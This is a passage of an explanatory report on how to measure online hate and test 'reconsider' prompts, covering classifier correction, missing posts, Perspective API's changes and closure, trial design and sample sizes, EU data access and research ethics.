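3. An unlabelled post keeps its prediction. A labelled post gets its prediction plus (human label − prediction) ÷ probability of selection.
4. Researchers compare the average of these values between the groups.

Suppose the model gives a set of posts a prediction of 0.1, and people label 1% of them. A labelled post gets a value of 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 90.1 if people find it hateful and −9.9 if they find it harmless, while unlabelled posts keep the value 0.1. The labelled values are so extreme because each labelled post stands in for a hundred similar ones. If 20% of the posts are really hateful, the values across the whole set average out to 0.20, even though the model predicted 0.10.

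Every post must have some chance of being selected for labeling. If researchers label only posts that the classifier scores high, they can't correct for disguised hate that it scores low. But if they rarely label low-scoring posts, each hateful one they find changes the estimate a lot, which makes it noisier.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on 17 collections of text, using a language model that is now very old. In one task, the model identified the type of hate correctly only 36% of the time. When they estimated how common each type was from its uncorrected labels, the 95% intervals contained the true figure only 17% of the time. Applying the correction with 100 expert labels raised this to 94%. The typical error was then 3.6 percentage points, barely better than the 3.7 points from the expert labels alone.

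Baumann and colleagues compared 21 remedies and reached a similar conclusion. Corrections brought false discoveries down to the expected level, but they also increased the share of real effects that researchers missed, in some cases by up to 60 percentage points. The correction is still worth making, because much of the apparent precision of uncorrected scores was false. But a weak classifier combined with a few human labels can't replace a large number of human labels.

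All these methods also assume that the human labels are right. People agree only moderately about what counts as hateful, so researchers need to give labellers clear instructions and collect several labels for each post. If labellers don't recognise disguised slurs and mark them as harmless, the correction will repeat that mistake across the whole trial.

### Posts that vanish before anyone counts them

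A classifier cannot score posts that are gone by the time researchers collect them. *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (2023) examined missing tweets about controversial topics and found that account suspensions were the main cause. Since platforms suspend people for breaking the rules, the remaining posts will tend to make a discussion look more civil than it was.

Missing posts distort the comparison in a randomised trial if they disappear at different rates in the two groups. Suppose both groups write 100 hateful posts, and people delete 5 in the control group and 15 in the treatment group before the researchers collect them. The treatment group will seem to have written 11% fewer hateful posts, even though it wrote just as many. The extra deletions do spare later readers from seeing those posts.

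Posts also went missing from Twitter's own checks. Katsaros and colleagues selected 1,500 revised replies for labelling, but annotators could read only 1,113. The rest were unavailable, for reasons such as having been deleted or become private. The annotators found that 34% of the replies they read were no longer offensive. Depending on what the missing replies contained, the share among all 1,500 could be anywhere from 25% to 51%.

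In Nigeria, 4,649 accounts were suspended, deactivated or made private during the follow-up. The two groups lost similar numbers of accounts, but the kinds of people lost may have differed. If X suspended the most hateful users in one group while milder users quit in the other, the comparison would be biased even if the numbers matched.

Researchers can avoid much of this by saving posts as soon as they appear and recording deletions separately. They would then know both how much hate people wrote and how much of it stayed up.

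### When the classifier changes or closes

Companies retrain their classifiers, often without telling anyone. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored a well-known set of about 100,000 text snippets that Perspective API had first scored by September 2020. The API originally rated 21,744 of them toxic, but in February 2023 it rated 11,676 of the same snippets toxic.

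A before-and-after study spanning those dates could have reported a 46% fall in toxicity even if nobody had changed what they wrote. A randomised trial is safer because a new version of the classifier affects both groups at once, but a version that is better at spotting disguised words would still change the treatment group's count more.

Retraining the classifier also makes comparisons between scores from different studies unreliable. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored text in a public ranking of 37 language models, one model moved from 35th place to 23rd, although the ranking was about six months old. They advise researchers to score all the texts in a comparison at the same time and to publish the date of scoring.

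That advice will be impossible to follow once Perspective API closes. Jigsaw will not help users move to another service, and it stopped accepting requests for larger quotas after February. Researchers who still have the texts from an old trial have until the end of 2026 to rescore them within their existing quotas.

Hartmann and colleagues' survey shows how many kinds of research this affects. Apart from 18 critiques, they sorted the 241 papers by how researchers used Perspective API:

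| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| A system to test or compare with other classifiers | 83 |
| A test of what language models write | 61 |
| A measure of online discussion | 50 |
| A filter for language models' training data | 29 |

After the closure, other researchers can reanalyse any scores that a study saved, but they can't check those scores, score new posts in the same way or repeat a trial with the same trigger. If a new trial with a different classifier gets a different result, it will be hard to tell whether people responded differently or the classifier flagged different posts.

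To preserve some of the record, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective API's scores for 5.9 million snippets of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can score the same texts with a new classifier and compare the results. But the archive contains only scores and identification numbers, so researchers have to find the texts in the original datasets, and some may be gone. The scores are also recent and may differ from those an older study used.

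Switching to another company's service could cause the same problem again. OpenAI's moderation service is also free, but Hartmann and colleagues note that the company can change the model behind it without changing its name. They recommend models with clear version numbers that researchers can download and keep, which prevents silent changes but not errors.

### Can a toxicity score stand in for hate?

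Even a perfect measure of toxicity could be misleading about hate. Suppose people on a site write 100 toxic posts a day, of which 10 are hateful and 90 are ordinary insults. A prompt that reduces ordinary insults by 10% but has no effect on hate would cut toxic posts by 9%. A warning that halves hate but has no effect on ordinary insults would cut them by only 5%. The prompt would look better if success were measured by toxicity, even though it did not reduce hate.

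Toxicity is a fair stand-in for hate only if an intervention reduces hate and other toxic text by about the same proportion, and there is little reason to expect that. Someone who swears in an argument may welcome a chance to calm down, while someone who thinks an ethnic group is inferior may just say so more politely.

Perspective API's scores are also an imperfect measure of toxicity, and do worse on related ideas. Hartmann and colleagues report several examples:

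- Gervais and colleagues (2025) compared its scores with human labels for incivility in tweets by members of the United States Congress. On a measure that combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1, it reached 0.33 at best.
- Ghosh and colleagues (2021) found that it scored an abusive word at 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi.
- Talas and Hutchings (2023) found that it reads only the first 501 characters of a text, so it misses an insult at the end of a long post.

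Toxicity scores can still be useful for research on hate despite these weaknesses, because the correction methods don't require the classifier to measure the same thing as the human labelers. Researchers could have people label a sample for hate, then use toxicity scores to make the estimate more precise. If the scores are only loosely related to the labels, they will add little precision, but they won't bias the estimate or make it measure toxicity instead of hate.

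### Should targets decide?

People targeted by hate are often better at identifying it than a classifier or a hired labeller. They may recognise a coded insult, or know that a slur came from a friend who belongs to the same group. Asking them also shows whether their experience of the site has improved, which a count of posts can't measure.

Counting users' reports to the platform is a poor way to measure whether hate has fallen. In Nextdoor's trial of guidelines, reports fell although human readers saw no improvement in the comments. People may also stop reporting because they fear retaliation or think the platform won't act. And they can't report a post that a filter has hidden from them, so reports may fall even if people write as much hate as before.

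Researchers could avoid some of these problems by regularly surveying a random sample of people from targeted groups. The survey would ask whether they had received or seen hateful posts in the past week, and how much the posts had affected them. The answers wouldn't depend on anyone's willingness to complain, but they would still depend on memory and on what each person considers hateful, so they should be a separate outcome alongside human-labelled posts.

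The survey should sample people who were using the site before the trial began, including those who have since left. If abuse drives away the targets it affects most, a survey of the remaining users will miss them.

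## How should such an intervention be tested?

Suppose a discussion site with two million monthly users wants to know whether a reconsider prompt would reduce offensive comments. The trial isn't hard to design, but to detect an effect as large as Twitter's, the site would need about 33,000 people in each group, all of whom had just tried to post something offensive. Few researchers outside the biggest platforms can find that many.

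### The trial, step by step

The site could copy most of Twitter's design and add a period without prompts at the end:

1. When someone presses "Post", a classifier scores the comment. The first time one of a person's comments reaches the threshold, chance assigns that person to the treatment group or the control group, where they stay.
2. People in the treatment group see the prompt on this comment and on later ones that reach the threshold. In the control group, comments appear as usual, but the software logs every occasion on which it would have shown a prompt.
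3. After 28 days, the prompts stop for that person.
4. The site goes on counting their comments for another 28 days.
5. Analysts compare everyone assigned to the treatment group with everyone assigned to the control group, including people who ignored the prompt or left the site.

Without the log of would-be prompts, the site could identify who triggered a prompt in the treatment group but not who would have triggered one in the control group. It might then compare people who write offensive comments with people who mostly don't. The site can also use the log to check whether people in the treatment group later draft fewer offensive comments or just cancel more of them.

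The site should count similar drafts that one person writes within a few minutes as a single attempt. People who see a prompt may cancel the comment, retype it and see a second prompt, which nobody in the control group has a reason to do.

Comparing the sizes of the two groups is a useful check on the software. Twitter's two groups differed by only 50 people, well within what chance would produce. If the site enrols 40,000 people and the groups differ by more than about 400, the team should look for a bug, such as a prompt that crashes an old version of the app before the software logs it.

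Giving everyone the same 28 days makes the results easier to interpret. In the Twitter experiment, people joined throughout the six weeks, so those who joined near the end had little time to change. Katsaros and colleagues also report that 63% of participants wrote only one qualifying reply and 8% wrote five or more, so the prompt had only one chance to affect most people.

The second 28 days would test whether people go back to their old habits once the prompts stop, which Twitter's trial couldn't do. If a quarter of the effect remained, the site would need 16 times as many people to detect it as to detect the full effect. In practice, the site could only find out whether most of a large effect had lasted.

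If the site consists of many small communities, it could randomise whole communities to limit spillovers, though this would take even more people.

### Deciding what to count

Before anyone joins the trial, the site should publish a plan that names one main outcome. A sensible choice is the number of offensive comments each person posts in their first 28 days, including the comment that triggered their assignment to a group. The site should correct the classifier's count using human labels on a random sample of comments from each group. The labellers can mark hate speech separately, but it will probably be too rare for the trial to measure the effect on it precisely.

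The plan should also cover several decisions that could change the result:

- **The classifier:** which version the site will use, and at what threshold.
- **People who leave:** someone who quits has posted nothing since, so their later count is zero rather than missing. Analysts should report departures and total comments separately, in case the prompt works by driving people away.
- **Extreme counts:** a few people may post hundreds of offensive comments. Capping everyone at 100, say, makes the estimate more precise, but it hides changes among the worst offenders.
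- **The end date:** if analysts check the results five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as they see a significant difference, a useless prompt has about a 14% chance of appearing to have an effect, instead of 5%.

A mid-sized site should start by testing one prompt against no prompt, as Katsaros and colleagues did, because two prompts usually differ less from each other than either does from no prompt. If one prompt cut offensive comments by 6.4% and another by 3.2%, the site would need about 132,000 people per group to detect the difference between them.

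### How many people does it take?

The answer depends on the size of the effect and on how much people differ from one another. In Twitter's control group, people sent an average of 6.20 offensive replies with a standard deviation of 18.37. The usual formula is:

people per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference to detect)²

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the prompt does nothing. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size. A 6.4% fall is a difference of about 0.40 replies, so the trial needs 15.7 × (18.37 ÷ 0.40)², or about 33,000 people per group.

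| Fall to detect | Offensive replies per person | People per group | People per group, adjusting for earlier behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.63 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 14,000 | 7,000 |
| 6.4% | 0.40 | 33,000 | 17,000 |
| 2.5% | 0.16 | 220,000 | 112,000 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people. Twitter's trial, with about 109,500 people per group, could reliably detect a fall of about 3.5%. Even that would have been too small to pick up an effect like the 2.5% reduction in the Nigerian trial, if people's counts had varied as much as they did on Twitter. (Nextdoor's members wrote so few offensive comments that its trial would have needed millions of people.)

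The last column shows how much the site can save by using data it already has. Someone who wrote 40 offensive comments last month will probably write many this month too, whichever group they are in. Analysts can predict each person's count from their past behaviour, then compare the groups on how far the actual counts are above or below the predictions. This removes much of the variation that has nothing to do with the prompt.

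If the correlation between earlier and later counts is r, the number of participants needed falls to 1 − r² times the original number. A correlation of 0.5 cuts the number by a quarter, 0.7 by about half (the figure used in the table), and 0.9 by four fifths. The site can calculate its own correlation from old logs before the test starts. The reduction will be smaller if many participants have no earlier counts because they are new.

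Analysts should adjust only for what people did before they joined the trial. For example, the number of prompts someone saw depends partly on whether the first one changed their behaviour, so adjusting for it could remove part of the prompts' effect.

If 2% of the site's users try to post an offensive comment while enrolment is open, the trial will have 20,000 people per group. That is enough to detect a fall of about 8.3%, but not Twitter's 6.4%. With the adjustment and a correlation of 0.7, the trial could detect a fall of about 5.9%. The adjustment takes almost no extra work and could determine whether the trial is worth running.

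### Why small trials exaggerate

Suppose the site enrols only 2,000 people per group, without adjusting for earlier behaviour, and the prompt really does cut offensive comments by 6.4%. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.58 comments. The difference would have to be at least 1.96 times that, or 1.14 comments (18%), to be statistically significant. Any significant estimate from this trial would therefore be far from the true 6.4% reduction.

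If 1,000 sites each ran this trial, the results would look roughly like this:

| Result | Trials | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Significant fall | 101 | 23% fewer offensive comments |
| No significant difference | 895 | Somewhere near the truth, but very uncertain |
| Significant rise | 4 | About 20% more offensive comments |

A reader who saw only the statistically significant reductions would think the prompt was more than three times as effective as it is. With 33,000 people per group, the significant results would average a reduction of about 7%, only slightly more than the true effect.

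The exaggeration comes from paying attention only to results that pass the test, even though every site reported its results honestly. A small trial passes only when chance has pushed its estimate a long way. This is a good reason to be sceptical of large effects found in groups of 50 people, such as Munger's, even when the researchers were careful.

Small trials are still worth running if researchers publish all of them with their margins of error. Together, seventeen trials of 2,000 people per group contain about as much information as one trial of 34,000 per group. But if researchers leave out the disappointing results, the combined estimate will be exaggerated too.

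### Who can run a trial like this?

Most researchers don't own a platform. Condom-Tibau and colleagues compare the alternatives on nine properties, including realism, control over what participants see and how easily someone else could repeat the experiment. For a reconsider prompt, the options look like this:

| Setting | Could it test the prompt? | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's own trial | Yes, on everyone who triggers it | Outsiders need the company's permission and can't easily repeat it |
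| Outside accounts that reply or advertise | No, they can't see a comment before it is public | Little control over who sees the message, and consent is difficult |
| Browser extension | Yes, on people who install it | Few participants, and a site redesign can break it |
| Imitation site with real people | Yes | Participants have no real friends or reputations there |
| Simulated network of AI agents | Only on the agents | Results depend on assumptions about how people behave |
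| Open platform such as Bluesky | Yes, in a modified app | People have to choose the app, and building it takes a lot of engineering |

Condom-Tibau and colleagues found throughout that real platforms are realistic but hard to control, while artificial settings are easy to control and repeat but leave out much of what shapes people's behaviour online. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments on a three-point scale, so they are useful as a checklist but not as measurements.

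Artificial settings can still help with preparation. An imitation site is an inexpensive way to find out whether people understand the prompt. Analysts can use a simulation to check whether their statistical method recovers an effect they put in themselves. Neither can predict how many offensive comments a site's real users will write next month.

### Running the trial on Bluesky

On most platforms, one company controls the app, the feed and the moderation system. Bluesky separates them. Anyone can build an app, a feed or a moderation service that works with existing Bluesky accounts, and people who switch apps keep their followers and posts. Condom-Tibau and colleagues describe how researchers could use this to test warning labels on misinformation. The same approach would work for a reconsider prompt:

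1. Researchers copy the official app, whose code is public, and add a classifier and the prompt. They have to remove Bluesky's branding, write their own privacy policy and stop the app from sending usage data to Bluesky.
2. An ethics board reviews the plan, and the researchers register it publicly.
3. Volunteers read about the study, consent and install the app, which randomly assigns them to a group when they first write something that reaches the threshold.
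4. The app logs prompts and would-be prompts, while Bluesky's public data stream supplies everything participants post.
5. At the end, the researchers explain the study to participants and publish the code, so that others can repeat it.

The public data stream would solve a problem the extension trials had. If a participant goes back to the official app, researchers lose that person's drafts but can still measure the main outcome by counting their public posts. This lets them analyse everyone they assigned. They can also see how people outside the trial reply.

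The main obstacle would be recruiting enough people. The largest browser-extension trial in this field, in which Stray and colleagues reordered feeds, started with about 17,000 people, and most volunteers for a study like this would rarely write anything offensive. If one in ten did, a trial that needed 33,000 such people in each of two groups would have to recruit 660,000. Bluesky is therefore better suited to testing outcomes that vary less, or interventions that affect everyone's feed.

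Condom-Tibau and colleagues rate trials on open platforms as highly realistic and extensions as less so, but the first rating looks generous given their own example. They would recruit some people who had never used Bluesky, which they acknowledge makes the trial less realistic. They would also hide participants' new posts from everyone outside the study, to avoid involving people who hadn't consented. In a trial of a reconsider prompt, people outside the study would therefore never see insults aimed at them or be able to answer back, which removes much of what the prompt is supposed to prevent.

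### Tests that companies don't publish

Platforms constantly run randomised trials of new features but rarely disclose them. Several had introduced prompts like Twitter's by 2021, and some presumably know how well their prompts worked. If companies publish mainly the tests that make them look good, the average published effect will be too high, even if every trial was large and well run. Twitter's paper is a partial exception, since it reported that one of the researchers' predictions had failed.

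Outside researchers have also lost much of the data they used to check such claims. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter withdrew free access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, a year later. The reply and warning trials by Munger, by Yildirim and colleagues and by Hangartner and colleagues all predate both changes. A British taskforce, in a report with Boutopoulou as lead author, concluded that researchers still face significant barriers, according to Gardener (2026) in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*.

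The European Union has gone further and created a legal right to data. Under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, researchers who study risks to society, or what platforms do to reduce them, have two options. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains both (Coimisiún na Meán is the Irish regulator, which handles most of the big platforms because their European headquarters are in Ireland):

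- For public posts, researchers apply directly to the platform.
- For data that only the platform holds, they apply to a national regulator. They must show, among other things, that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interests, can keep the data secure and need everything they ask for.

The second option could in principle give researchers the results of old company tests. Researchers have asked for this kind of data, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search* (Bruns, 2026), which contains Bruns's notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Weller pointed out that applicants have to work out for themselves what data a platform might hold. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but so far these are superficial.

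So far the second option has produced very little. It opened in October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). That month, an official said that nobody had obtained data yet but that the process was improving, Brandstätter reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). By Weller's talk in mid-September, regulators still hadn't approved any applications.

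In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their application for TikTok data about paid political content was rejected. They applied on the day the system opened and heard almost four months later that they had failed five of the seven criteria. They hadn't proved that they worked at universities, because their documents weren't in a language the Irish regulator accepts. They advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

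According to Tech Policy Press, successful applicants may also wait up to 175 working days, or close to nine months, if the platform objects and the parties go to mediation. Researchers who want to compare prompts on two platforms have to apply twice.

The public-data option has been easier to enforce. The Commission has opened several proceedings and fined X, in part over its duty to give researchers public data. But public data can't show how many people saw a prompt and cancelled their comment.

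The law also covers only platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Reddit joined the list in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), but a site with two million users is far too small. Article 40 gives researchers access to data without letting them change what users see. They could use the data to analyse a trial that a platform had already run, but they would need the platform's help to run a new one.

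### Should people know they are in an experiment?

Platforms usually don't tell people that they are part of a test. Before Twitter's trial, the company's privacy, policy, legal and research departments reviewed the plan, and a team looked for ways it could go wrong. This may be more than the law requires, but everyone involved worked for Twitter, which wanted the result.

The usual argument for secrecy is that people behave differently when they know someone is watching. University of Zurich researchers relied on it in an experiment that caused an outcry in 2025. They posted AI-written comments on Reddit's r/changemyview to test whether these could change people's minds, and told the community only afterwards. The researchers gave some of the accounts invented identities, including that of a sexual assault survivor. The community's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, so its moderators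 complained to the university. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. Condom-Tibau and colleagues cite the case in warning that breaking a platform's rules can have legal consequences.

People objected to more than the secrecy. The members had come to argue with other people, and some had replied to painful personal stories that weren't true. A stranger's comment that says "please don't use that word" involves much less deception, even if the stranger is a researcher.

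Still, several trials of counter-speech also used invented people, including those by Munger and by Siegel and Badaan. They sent one short message to people who had used slurs in public, so the harm is smaller and the purpose easier to defend. But the people who received the messages had not agreed to take part in a study.

Researchers who test replies can't ask for consent beforehand without revealing the experiment. But they can avoid made-up life stories, follow the community's rules and explain the study to everyone afterwards. If the community has moderators, researchers can ask them first, as Matias did on r/science. Moderators can't consent for every member, but they may notice risks that an ethics board would miss.

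A reconsider prompt is easier to justify because users can see what it does, and people in the control group use the site as they did before. The site could announce that it is testing ways to reduce abuse and let anyone opt out. If people opt out before random assignment, the comparison stays fair, though the result applies only to those who stayed in. If they can withdraw later, more people may do so in the group that sees the prompts, which would make the groups no longer comparable.

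Logging unsent drafts may be more intrusive than the prompt itself. Someone who deletes an angry comment before posting it reasonably expects that nobody has kept it. For privacy reasons, Twitter didn't show its outside annotators the original versions of revised replies. The site running the test could go further and keep only the score and time of each unsent draft. It would lose little information, because the main outcome depends on what people post.
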